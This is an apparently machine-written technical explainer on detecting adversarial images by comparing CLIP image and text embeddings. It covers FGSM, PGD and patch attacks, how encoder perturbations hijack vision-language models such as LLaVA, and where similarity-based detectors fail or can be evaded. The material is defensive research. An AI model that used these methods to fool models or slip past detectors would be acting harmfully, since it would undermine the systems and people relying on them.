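# Detecting adversarial images by comparing image and text embeddings

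## Image-text similarity, adversarial perturbations and detection scores

An adversarial image is one altered to make a computer-vision model get it wrong, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. Some detectors look for these images by comparing them with text. They use models such as CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, which turns both images and sentences into vectors (lists of numbers). An altered image often matches a suitable sentence more or less closely than a clean one does, and a detector can measure that difference with an existing model, without retraining anything large. The hard parts are choosing the text and finding out whether the detector still works once attackers know about it.

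### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each output a vector called an embedding. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two networks together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Image and text embeddings have the same number of entries, so a program can compare any picture with any sentence. The embeddings have 512 entries in ViT-B/32, the version that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used to grade image captions in *CLIPScore*.

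The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths make no difference.

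Radford and colleagues took 32,768 image-text pairs at a time, computed the cosine of every image with every text, and adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the roughly one billion false pairings scored lower. For image number i in such a batch, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

−log [ exp(cos(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

with the sum running over all the texts in the batch. A mirror-image term compares each text with all the images. The number τ, the temperature, controls how much small differences in cosine count. Training adjusts τ as well, and it ended at 1/100 according to Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*. The loss is small when an image's own text clearly outscores the others. Nothing in it requires the winning score to come near 1.

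The same embeddings can be used to classify pictures. To sort pictures into dogs, cats and cars, we write a prompt for each class ("a photo of a dog" and so on), embed the prompts and the picture, and choose the class whose prompt has the highest cosine with the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the task. As an invented example, suppose a picture scores 0.27 with the dog prompt, 0.22 with the cat prompt and 0.17 with the car prompt. Dividing by τ gives 27, 22 and 17. A softmax, the standard way to turn such numbers into probabilities, then gives dog about 99.3%, so a cosine difference of 0.05 is large.

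The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. This matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. The scores depend on how the text is worded, so a detector built on them does too. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare label, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different prompts. A bare word can be ambiguous (ImageNet includes both the bird and the machine called a crane), and single words were rare among the texts in CLIP's training data.

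### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

A newcomer would expect a picture and its own caption to score close to 1. With the original CLIP models they come nowhere near it. Hessel and colleagues generally saw cosines from roughly zero to roughly 0.4, and never a negative one. Eslami and de Melo (2024), in *Mitigate the Gap*, found an average of about 0.22 for image-caption pairs from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees. For pictures that an image generator made from a prompt, typical values are around 0.3, according to *Faster Diffusion* (2023). About 0.2 to 0.35 is a fair working range for a matching pair, but it is a rule of thumb pieced together from these reports, and nobody should treat it as a measured interval. (Published figures around 0.75 are often the same cosines times 2.5, a rescaling that Hessel and colleagues introduced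 to make the numbers easier to read.)

Image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space, a separation that Liang and colleagues named the modality gap. They embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, scaled every embedding to length one, and found that the centre of the image embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the caption embeddings. They argue that the gap exists before training starts, because a network with random weights maps its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. Training on the contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart.

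*It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives more direct evidence that the loss causes the gap. The researchers replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, made the two sets of embeddings overlap before training, and gave both encoders identical images. This removed the other obvious causes of a gap, but after training, a linear boundary still separated the two sets perfectly.

The modality gap does surprisingly little harm to matching. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that the right caption only has to score higher than the wrong ones, whatever the absolute scores. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) supports this with measurements of SigLIP 2, a newer encoder pair, which has a wider gap on COCO than CLIP ViT-B/32 (1.05 against 0.82) but ranks the true match first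 more often (81% of the time against 71%, with 256 candidates). Narrowing the gap does not guarantee better classification either, because the change can reorder the classes, as *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) argues.

A cosine of 0.25 is informative only when compared with the scores of clean images of the same kind from the same encoder, or with the scores of other texts for the same image. A detection threshold copied from a paper that used a different encoder will probably fail, because typical scores vary between encoders. When Eslami and de Melo trained a CLIP model from scratch on a smaller dataset, its matching pairs averaged 0.38 to 0.47, while those of their redesigned version, AlignCLIP, averaged 0.62 to 0.67.

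Image-image and text-text similarities need separate baselines. *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes that CLIP's loss does not directly constrain these similarities. In COCO measurements from *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), pairs within one modality averaged around 0.3, so two different photographs can easily score as high as a photograph and its own caption.

### Perturbations, patches and what the attacker can see

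An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image x, computed so that a model makes an error on the resulting image x′. The model the attacker wants to fool is called the target model. To keep the change hard to see, the attacker stays within a perturbation budget, ε, which is usually a limit on how much any single pixel value may change. A common choice is ε = 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. In an ordinary image file, where values run from 0 to 255, this allows a value of 100 to become anything from 92 to 108. Other attacks, such as Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, instead measure the Euclidean length of the whole change, which allows a few pixels to change more if the rest stay the same.

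The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) spends the whole budget in one step. Let L(x, y) be the target model's loss on image x with correct answer y, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

A final clipping step keeps all values within the valid brightness range.

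Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, y)) )

PGD starts from x or from a random point within ε of it. After each step, the projection Π moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. It also clips values to the valid brightness range. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) used typical settings for their tests in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*: ε = 8/255 and α = ε/4, so four steps in the same direction reach the limit. PGD usually fools a model more reliably than FGSM at the same ε because it can adjust its direction between steps, while FGSM's single long step can overshoot.

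An adversarial patch follows different rules. The attacker picks a region of the image and may set the pixels inside it to any valid colour, while everything outside stays untouched:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here m is a mask with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, p holds the patch's pixels, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only within a limited area. A patch is plainly visible, and an attacker can print one and stick it on a real object.

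Any of these attacks can be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. To make FGSM or PGD targeted, the attacker replaces y in the formula with the chosen answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Attackers also differ in what they know and can access. In a white-box attack, they have the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transferred attack, they compute the perturbation on a substitute model they have full access to, and it often fools the real target too. Some black-box attacks use no gradients. The Square attack, for example, tries changes to the image and keeps those that work, judging by the target's responses. An adaptive attacker also knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the target.

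When a detector is used, it matters which model supplied the gradients for the attack. The detector measures similarity with a checking encoder, which may be part of the target model or separate from it. Krakover and colleagues attacked ordinary image classifiers and measured the results with CLIP, so their white-box attacks were white-box only for the classifier. Any effect they measured with CLIP had transferred from a perturbation designed for a different network.

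### How an attack on the encoder reaches models that write text

Many vision-language models that answer questions about pictures contain a CLIP-type image encoder. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting component converts these into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two open models from 2023, both use the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 with its weights frozen. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so a perturbation that shifts the encoder's output changes the input to every later component.

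In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used an untargeted attack with a budget of only 2/255 to cut LLaVA-1.5's captioning score on COCO from 115.5 to 4.0 (CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions). The model's accuracy on the question-answering set VQAv2 fell from 74.5% to 2.9%, and to zero at 4/255. In one of their targeted attacks, also at 4/255, an altered photograph of a busy city street made LLaVA write an invitation to visit a web address.

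The best evidence that the encoder is the weak point comes from replacing it. With a CLIP encoder given extra training against perturbations, and the language model and connecting component unchanged, the captioning score at 2/255 rose from 4.0 to 53.6, while the score on clean images fell slightly, from 115.5 to 109.9. The loss under attack is still large, but the swap would probably not have helped so much if the problem were mainly in the language model. Newer systems with their own encoders may behave differently.

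Schlarmann and colleagues note that these models use the embedding without scaling it to length one. A perturbation could therefore, in principle, change the embedding's length, and with it the text the model writes, without changing the cosine. A check based on cosine similarity would miss such a perturbation.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Making a model robust means changing it, typically by training it on perturbed images so that it still answers correctly under attack. Villani, Maljkovic and colleagues (2024) describe this training as resource-intensive in *Robust image classification with multi-modal large language models*. Detection leaves the model unchanged and only picks out suspicious images, so even a perfect detector doesn't provide the correct answer for an attacked image.

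A detector gives each image x a suspicion score s(x) and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold t. When the detector compares images with a reference text, the score can simply be the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings if attacked images match the text better than clean ones do, or its negative if they match it worse.

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Take ten images, five attacked and five clean, with these invented scores:

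- attacked: 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.30
- clean: 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.45 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The example has 5 × 5 = 25 such pairs. The attacked images at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 each score higher than all five clean ones, the one at 0.50 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three, so the AUC is 22/25 = 0.88. A score that carries no information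 gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the score separates the two groups but tends to be higher for clean images, and flipping its sign corrects this.

A detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms to be practical, because AUC doesn't account for how rare attacks are. Suppose that ten images in 10,000 are attacks. At the middle threshold in the table, the detector would flag eight of the ten, along with 1,998 clean images. With a false-positive rate of 1% and the same true-positive rate, it would still raise about 100 false alarms while catching eight attacks. The true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate is therefore more useful than AUC to someone who has to run the detector. An operator can set such a threshold without any attacked images by scoring a large sample of clean ones and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed.

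## How an attack changes the similarity, and in which direction

An attacker can raise an image's similarity to its text about as easily as lower it, so the simplest detector, which flags every image that matches its text poorly, would miss many attacks. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) lowered CLIP ViT-B/32's scores for good images and raised them for bad ones, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The cosine similarity for images of plain noise rose from 0.20 to 0.30, which is about the level of a real match and higher than for pictures that an editing program had made to fit the text.

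Whether an attack raises or lowers the similarity depends on which text the detector uses and which model the attacker computed the perturbation for. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

### How far one step can move the score

Let s(x) be the cosine similarity between an image x and a fixed reference text, and let g be the gradient of s with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, the change in similarity is roughly the sum of the separate effects of all the pixel values:

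s(x + δ) − s(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

The attacker may set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and ε. To lower s as much as possible, they choose −ε wherever gᵢ is positive and +ε wherever it is negative. This is an FGSM step against the similarity, δ = −ε · sign(g). Every term in the sum then equals −ε|gᵢ|, so

Δs ≈ −ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

Reversing all the signs raises the similarity by the same amount.

This works so well because many tiny effects add up. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 pixel values. For illustration, suppose the mean absolute gradient is 0.00005, so that taking one value from black to full brightness would change the cosine by 0.00005. The absolute gradients add up to about 7.5, and multiplying by 8/255 gives a fall of about 0.24. A good match at 0.27 would drop to 0.03.

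If each pixel value instead moves by the same 8/255 but up or down at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change is ε√(Σᵢ gᵢ²), which is about 0.0006 if all the gradients have the same size and slightly more if they vary. With gradients of equal size, the attack is √150,528, or nearly 400, times as effective as random noise of the same strength. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper that introduced FGSM, explains adversarial images this way, as a result of networks behaving too much like linear functions.

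An attacker can change the similarity more when the image is larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of absolute gradients grows as the square root of the number of inputs. Doubling an image's width and height would then double the change one step can achieve.

The assumed gradient of 0.00005 is, if anything, too small. The attack on CLIP raised the similarity of the noise images by 0.10 at a budget of 2/255, which requires a mean absolute gradient of at least 0.000085, averaged over the course of the attack. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) report a stronger attack in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They paired 100 ImageNet pictures with random wrong labels and used PGD to move each picture's embedding towards its label's in ImageBind, an encoder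 that builds on CLIP and also handles sound. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.09 to 0.57 at a budget of 1/255, which implies a mean absolute gradient of at least 0.0008 for an image of the same size.

### Where the linear estimate breaks down

Zhang and colleagues' results at larger budgets also show the limits of the formula. The average cosine measured was 0.87 at 4/255, 0.92 at 8/255 and 0.97 at 32/255, so most of the gain came from the first few brightness levels. If the gain at 1/255 had continued in a straight line, the cosine would have passed 2 at 4/255, which is impossible because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

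The gradient also changes as the attack alters the image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation on networks whose output is exactly linear within small regions of the input space. Clean images and their FGSM versions lay in different regions, and the networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The estimate is therefore less reliable in the direction an attacker uses than in a random one, and a single FGSM step can have much less effect than the formula predicts.

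At 8/255, the formula gives only a rough size and a likely sign for the change in similarity. It is almost useless for adversarial patches, where a pixel can change by the whole brightness range.

### When the attacker used another model's gradient

In a transferred attack, each pixel value still moves by ε, but only some of the moves lower s. If a share p of them do, and this has nothing to do with the size of the gradients, then

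Δs ≈ −(2p − 1) ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|

With the illustrative numbers above, the similarity doesn't change on average when p = 50%, falls by about 0.005 when p = 51%, and falls by about 0.024 when p = 55%. Even at 51%, the similarity moves eight times as far as it does under typical random noise.

That may still be too little to detect, because similarity scores vary much more among clean images. Zhang and colleagues found that matching pairs in ImageBind had an average similarity of 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If clean and attacked scores are both normally distributed with that standard deviation, a fall of 0.005 gives an AUC of 0.53, and a fall of 0.024 gives 0.63. The full fall of 0.24 would separate the two groups almost perfectly. A detector for transferred attacks therefore needs a score that varies little among clean images, or a reference text that changes when the attack succeeds.

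### What to expect from each reference text

The table gives the expected direction of change for five kinds of text, relative to a clean image scored with the same kind of text. "Checking encoder attacked" includes the case where the encoder is part of a larger target model, as CLIP is in LLaVA.

| Reference text | Checking encoder attacked | Another model attacked |
|---|---|---|
| True caption | Falls. The attacker usually wants to move the image away from its correct text. | Falls slightly or not at all. Only part of the perturbation lowers the score in this encoder. |
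| Attacker's target text | Rises, often above the level of real matches. The attack maximises this cosine. | Stays low, unless the two models are closely related or the attacker used several substitutes. |
| Target model's wrong answer | Stays about as high as for a clean image, or rises. The answer comes from the shifted embedding and so tends to match it. | Falls. The image embedding has hardly moved, but the text is now wrong. |
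| Prompt describing noise | Uncertain. The attack pushes towards or away from some other text, and the effect on this one is accidental. | Rises slightly if the encoder picks up fine noise. The exact wording matters. |
| Harmful query | Rises if the attacker wants the model to comply with such queries. The perturbation carries related content. | Uncertain. It depends on how much of the perturbation's effect transfers. |

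The evidence for these expectations is uneven. The expected fall in similarity to the true caption follows directly from how some attacks work. Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, trained a substitute model that embeds an image together with a question and places the result near the embedding of the correct answer. Their attack changes the image in small steps, within a limit of 8/255, to lower the cosine similarity between these two embeddings, and it also perturbs the wording of the question. They used the altered images and questions against other models, including ViLT and InstructBLIP, without any feedback from those models.

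In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, images attacked at 1/255 had a measured cosine similarity of 0.57 with the attacker's target text, about twice the 0.29 between ordinary images and their true labels. Flagging unusually high scores works only if the attacker raises the similarity more than necessary. The same researchers also tested an attack that used no gradients and stopped once the encoder matched the image to the false label. It succeeded 98% of the time with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, slightly below that of a genuine pair.

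A detector rarely has access to the target text. The attacker may supply that text as the image's caption, but then the two match well because the attacker altered the image to match it.

Unlike the other texts, the model's own answer can change when the image is attacked. If the attack fools a separate classifier but not the encoder used for checking, the similarity falls because the answer has changed, even though the image embedding has barely moved. Multi-Shield, the detector from Villani and colleagues, relies on this disagreement between the classifier and the encoder. The harmful-query row is based mainly on CIDER, a detector for images that get a model to comply with harmful requests, whose developers found that such images move closer to the query.

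### Two opposed assumptions about the checking encoder

Detectors that look for disagreement need a checking encoder that still matches the image with the right text after the attack has fooled the target model. Other detectors need an encoder that is sensitive to the attack, such as A4D (Krakover et al.), which compares images with prompts about noise and tampering. A4D works only if an almost invisible perturbation made for some other classifier measurably changes CLIP's embedding of the image.

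The similarity may plausibly stay steady when the model that computes it differs in architecture from the target and the attacker has worked on the target alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this with targeted attacks at 16/255, twice the usual budget. Perturbations made on a vision transformer (ViT) version of CLIP succeeded 0% to 1% of the time against encoders based on ResNet-50, and those made on ResNet-50 encoders never succeeded against the transformers. Between related encoders, however, the success rate was 88% to 100%. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, so a check that relies on the same encoder is likely to fail when the model does.

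Different architectures offer less protection against an attacker who plans for them. When Zhang and colleagues optimised each perturbation on a transformer and a ResNet-50 version of CLIP together, it fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and a partly trained version of AudioCLIP, another encoder that handles sound, 90% of the time. The perturbations did not transfer to the fully trained AudioCLIP. Only 3% worked directly on Titan, a commercial Amazon encoder whose design is not public, but up to 100,000 queries per image raised this to 42%. These figures count only cases where the encoder chose the attacker's exact label. They probably overstate how robust the encoders are, because an encoder can also move away from the right answer without choosing that label.

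An ordinary CLIP model is plausibly sensitive to fine noise, since nothing in its training forces the model to ignore it. Krakover and colleagues found that the average embedding of attacked images moved further from that of clean images as the attack budget grew. I expect the assumption to hold best when the clean images are all of similar quality.

 

Night-time phone pictures and heavily compressed files contain fine noise even without an attack, so a detector tuned on clean studio photographs would probably flag many of them. Perturbations that follow a picture's edges, or a patch in one corner, may look nothing like the noise the prompts describe.

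Detectors based on the two assumptions need different encoders. An attack at 2/255 raised ordinary CLIP's score for the noise images from 0.20 to 0.30, but barely changed the score from CLIP-JEM, a version of CLIP trained to be robust (0.091 before and 0.096 after). A robust encoder like this suits a detector that looks for disagreement, but it is a poor choice for one that relies on traces of noise, because the training has removed most of what that detector measures.

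Both assumptions can hold for the same encoder as long as the perturbation is small. In the earlier example, a picture of a dog scored 0.27 with the dog prompt and 0.22 with the cat prompt. If a transferred perturbation moves these scores by 0.01, the dog prompt still scores higher, but the perturbation might still be detectable in a carefully chosen score. A larger perturbation is easier to detect but more likely to make the encoder pick the wrong class. A builder can check both assumptions on images attacked using the target model, by counting how often the checking encoder still ranks the right text first and comparing the shift in the score with its spread on clean images.

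### Changes in the arrangement of many embeddings

When the attacker has targeted the checking encoder itself, the cosine similarity for a single image-text pair may look normal, but the image's embedding can still be in an unusual position relative to those of other images. In *Topological Signatures of Adversaries in Multimodal Alignments* (ICML 2025), Vu, Zollicoffer and colleagues looked for this in whole batches of images.

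Their method, persistent homology, treats the embeddings as a cloud of points. Imagine linking every two points that lie within a distance r of each other, and letting r grow from zero. Separate points merge into clusters, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the distance b at which each feature appears and the distance d at which it disappears. The total persistence of a cloud X is

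Pers(X) = Σ (d − b)^α

with the sum running over all features of one kind and α setting how much the long-lived ones count. For clusters, with α = 1, this is the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, so a scattered cloud scores higher than a tightly grouped one. Vu and colleagues computed the difference in total persistence between the image cloud and the text cloud, and added up the differences for all kinds of features. They also compared the two clouds with a second measure, a multi-scale kernel, which matches up the recorded pairs of b and d.

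They drew 10,000 test images from standard datasets, including CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet, and used five CLIP models and three versions of BLIP, a similar model from Salesforce. They kept the texts fixed and attacked the images with FGSM, PGD and three other methods to change the models' zero-shot answers. They kept only the successful attacks, then gradually replaced clean images with their attacked versions and tracked the two measures.

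At 4/255, the total-persistence difference rose steadily in 58 of the 65 combinations of dataset, model and attack in the paper's main results. Five of the seven exceptions involved FGSM. The kernel measure moved in a less consistent direction. For CLIP, it rose in 20 of 25 combinations on CIFAR-10 and fell in all 25 on ImageNet, while for BLIP on ImageNet it rose in 12 of 15. The direction of the change can therefore depend on the dataset or the model, even for a measure that responds reliably to attacks.

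Vu and colleagues suggest that an attack only has to make the model choose the wrong class, which doesn't require placing the image among the genuine members of that class. Attacked images would therefore be more scattered. In simulations with 500 and 1,000 points, more scatter lengthened the connecting network, and for one CIFAR-10 class they found that outputs varied more for attacked images than for clean ones. For FGSM, they hypothesize that the attacked images form new clusters of their own, which would explain why total persistence sometimes peaks in half-and-half mixtures and then falls.

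The detector based on this effect measures how much each image contributes to the mismatch and adds this information to SAMMD, an existing statistical test of whether two sets of images come from the same source. Each test used 50 images for CIFAR-10 or 100 for ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Under PGD on ImageNet, the reported gain over plain SAMMD was 3.6% at 1/255 and 14.3% at 4/255 for CLIP ViT-B/32, and 8.6% and 8.2% for CLIP ViT-L/14. For BLIP at 4/255, both tests detected every attacked batch, so there was no gain.

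The results are good evidence that attacks, including those on the encoder used for checking, disturb the joint arrangement of embeddings. They are less useful for deciding whether to accept a single upload, because the test needs a batch of images, plus 1,000 to 3,000 clean images for comparison, and classifies only the batch as a whole. Each test batch was also either entirely clean or entirely attacked, which is much easier to classify than a batch with one attacked image among fifty.

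## Checking an image against the caption supplied with it

The simplest detector of this kind measures how well an image matches the text supplied with it, and flags the image if the match is poor. It works without training or attacked images, but only if the operator has good reason to trust the text, and many applications have no such text.

### The procedure

The operator first sets a threshold:

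1. Collect a large sample of clean images with their texts, from the same source as the images the detector will later check.
2. Run the images and texts through the two frozen encoders and compute the cosine similarity of each pair.
3. Choose a tolerable false-positive rate, say 5%, and set the threshold t at the value that 5% of the clean pairs fall below.

For each new image, the detector then needs only a short routine:

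1. Obtain a text that describes the image and that an attacker could not have written or chosen, such as a museum's catalogue entry or a caption by a newspaper's own picture desk.
2. Encode the image and the text once each, and compute their cosine similarity.
3. Flag the image if the similarity is below t.

Checking an image against its supplied caption takes little compute. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports a time of about 6 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA A100 processor for a similar check that encodes each image once.

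Clean and new pairs must be prepared in the same way. CLIP's standard code shrinks a picture and crops it to a central square, so a wide photograph can lose what its caption names. The text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer captions must be cut.

The clean sample also has to be large. With 1,000 pairs, a 1% threshold depends on the ten lowest scores, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. With 10,000 pairs, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

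### A worked example

In a hypothetical photo archive, clean image-caption pairs have an average similarity of 0.28 (standard deviation 0.03). Attacked images, compared with their true captions, average 0.22 (standard deviation 0.04). Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution.

The difference between a random clean score and a random attacked score is then also normal, with a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

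AUC = Φ(0.06 / 0.05) = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the clean average:

t = 0.28 − 1.645 × 0.03 ≈ 0.2307

The share of attacked images below that threshold is

Φ((0.2307 − 0.22) / 0.04) ≈ Φ(0.27) ≈ 0.605

The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Clean images flagged | Threshold | Attacked images flagged |
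|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.242 | 70.5% |
| 5% | 0.231 | 60.5% |
| 1% | 0.210 | 40.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.187 | 20.7% |

Despite an AUC of 0.885, the detector misses about 40% of attacks at the 5% setting and about 60% at the 1% setting. An attacked photograph with the average score of 0.22 fails the check at the 5% setting but passes at the 1% setting. Since real attacks are usually rare, the lower rows of the table matter more than the upper ones.

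Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, can also make the detector look better than it is. On a test set that is half clean and half attacked, the best threshold here is about 0.249, which gives an accuracy of 81%. At that threshold, the detector catches 76% of attacks but flags 15% of clean images, which is far too many for most archives.

Real scores can behave much like the invented ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a reduced version of a detector that summarises an image's similarities to many general prompts. In one test, on CIFAR-10 under PGD, it had an AUC of 0.947 but caught only 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. Two normal distributions of equal width with that AUC would give a detection rate of 74% at the same false-alarm rate.

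Better captions can help as much as a better encoder. If more uniform captions cut the standard deviation of the clean scores to 0.02 and changed nothing else, the detector would catch 75% of attacks instead of 60% at the 5% setting, and 63% instead of 40% at the 1% setting.

A threshold set for one source can flag too many clean pictures from another. Suppose the archive starts accepting pictures from a second agency whose captions are vaguer, and that agency's clean pairs have an average similarity of 0.25 with the same standard deviation of 0.03. The threshold of 0.2307 would then flag 26% of the agency's clean pictures. An operator with several sources should set a threshold for each.

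### LMDF, a detector built on this idea

Sayem, Rakibul Hasan and Islam Anika (2025) describe a detector called LMDF in their thesis from Independent University, Bangladesh, *A Unified Lightweight Framework for Detecting Multimodal Attacks*. It computes the cosine similarity between image and text embeddings from frozen encoders such as CLIP and BLIP-2, a later model that connects an image encoder to a language model. They reason that a perturbation too small to see still measurably distorts the shared embedding space. Vu and colleagues' results on whole batches of images support that premise for attacks on CLIP itself.

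According to the abstract, the researchers tested LMDF on several datasets against FGSM, PGD and adversarial patches. They report an accuracy of up to 91.2% and an AUC of up to 0.950, at a cost of two forward passes and a similarity calculation. (The thesis also reports an AUC of 0.979, but this belongs to a separate detector for jailbreak prompts, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens.)

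If half the test images were attacked and the detector erred equally often on both halves, the reported accuracy of 91.2% would mean that it flagged 8.8% of clean images. If the scores for clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC of 0.950 would correspond to catching about 75% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate and 50% at 1%. The best possible accuracy on an evenly split test would then be about 88%, slightly below the reported 91.2%. The two figures may come from different experiments, the test set may not have been evenly split, or the scores may not be normally distributed.

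The abstract leaves open several things that a builder would need to know:

- Where the reference text came from, for example a dataset's own captions or the target model's answers.
- Which model the attacker fooled. The result would be much more impressive for an unrelated classifier than for the checking encoder itself.
- The perturbation budgets, and the size and position of the patches.
- The false-positive rate behind the accuracy figure, and whether the researchers chose the threshold on separate data.
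- Whether they tried any adaptive attack.

Scores based on CLIP similarities can vary widely from one dataset to the next. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested a detector that uses CLIP's highest class probability, which is computed from these similarities. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack on a ViT-B/32 encoder, its AUC was 0.58 on STL-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, and 0.995 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They also note that an attacked image may keep plausible image-text similarities, in which case a threshold on one similarity would miss it.

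LMDF demonstrates the idea reasonably well, but its figures are described in too little detail to predict how it would perform elsewhere. It is also a thesis rather than a journal article. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Cross-Modal Semantic Embeddings From Images and Text* (Park, Ryu and Choi, 2025, *IEEE Access*) starts from the related premise that adversarial images distort the features a classifier depends on.

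### Clean pairs that match badly

Many clean pictures score poorly against their own captions. Some captions are wrong, and others name almost nothing that an encoder could detect in the picture, such as "The minister arrives for a second day of talks" in a newspaper or "Our happiest day" on a wedding photograph.

Researchers who clean up training data use the same check to look for wrong captions, so their results show how well it works when nobody has attacked anything. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, gave 40% of the images in several captioned datasets a text that belonged to another image, and measured how well plain CLIP similarity separated the wrong pairs from the right ones. For photographs of cars, they used a dataset with real labelling errors from the web. The AUC depended heavily on the material:

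| Images and texts | AUC of plain similarity |
|---|---|
| Everyday photographs with captions (Flickr30k) | 0.948 |
| Everyday photographs with captions (COCO) | 0.938 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | 0.851 |
| Cars with model and year | 0.698 |
| Chest X-rays with radiology reports | 0.641 |

A plot summary mostly describes things that are not on the poster, and two model years of a car may differ only in a headlight. For the X-rays, the researchers used BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and texts, and took each wrong report from an X-ray with the same disease label. Even when they took the reports at random instead, the AUC rose only to 0.668.

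The choice of encoder made a large difference here. With CheXzero, an encoder trained on correctly paired X-rays and reports from the same collection, the AUC for the harder test rose from 0.641 to 0.884. An encoder trained from scratch on the collection's own data, in which 40% of the reports were wrong, still reached 0.765. For an unfamiliar type of image, training a small encoder on local data may therefore help more than any refinement of the threshold, but it loses the advantage of using an existing model.

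An operator can run the same test before building a detector by shuffling the captions of a few thousand clean images and measuring how well the similarity separates the true pairs from the shuffled ones. If the AUC is near 0.64, true pairs score hardly higher than mismatched ones, so an attack can lower the similarity only a little unless it pushes the score below that of ordinary mismatches.

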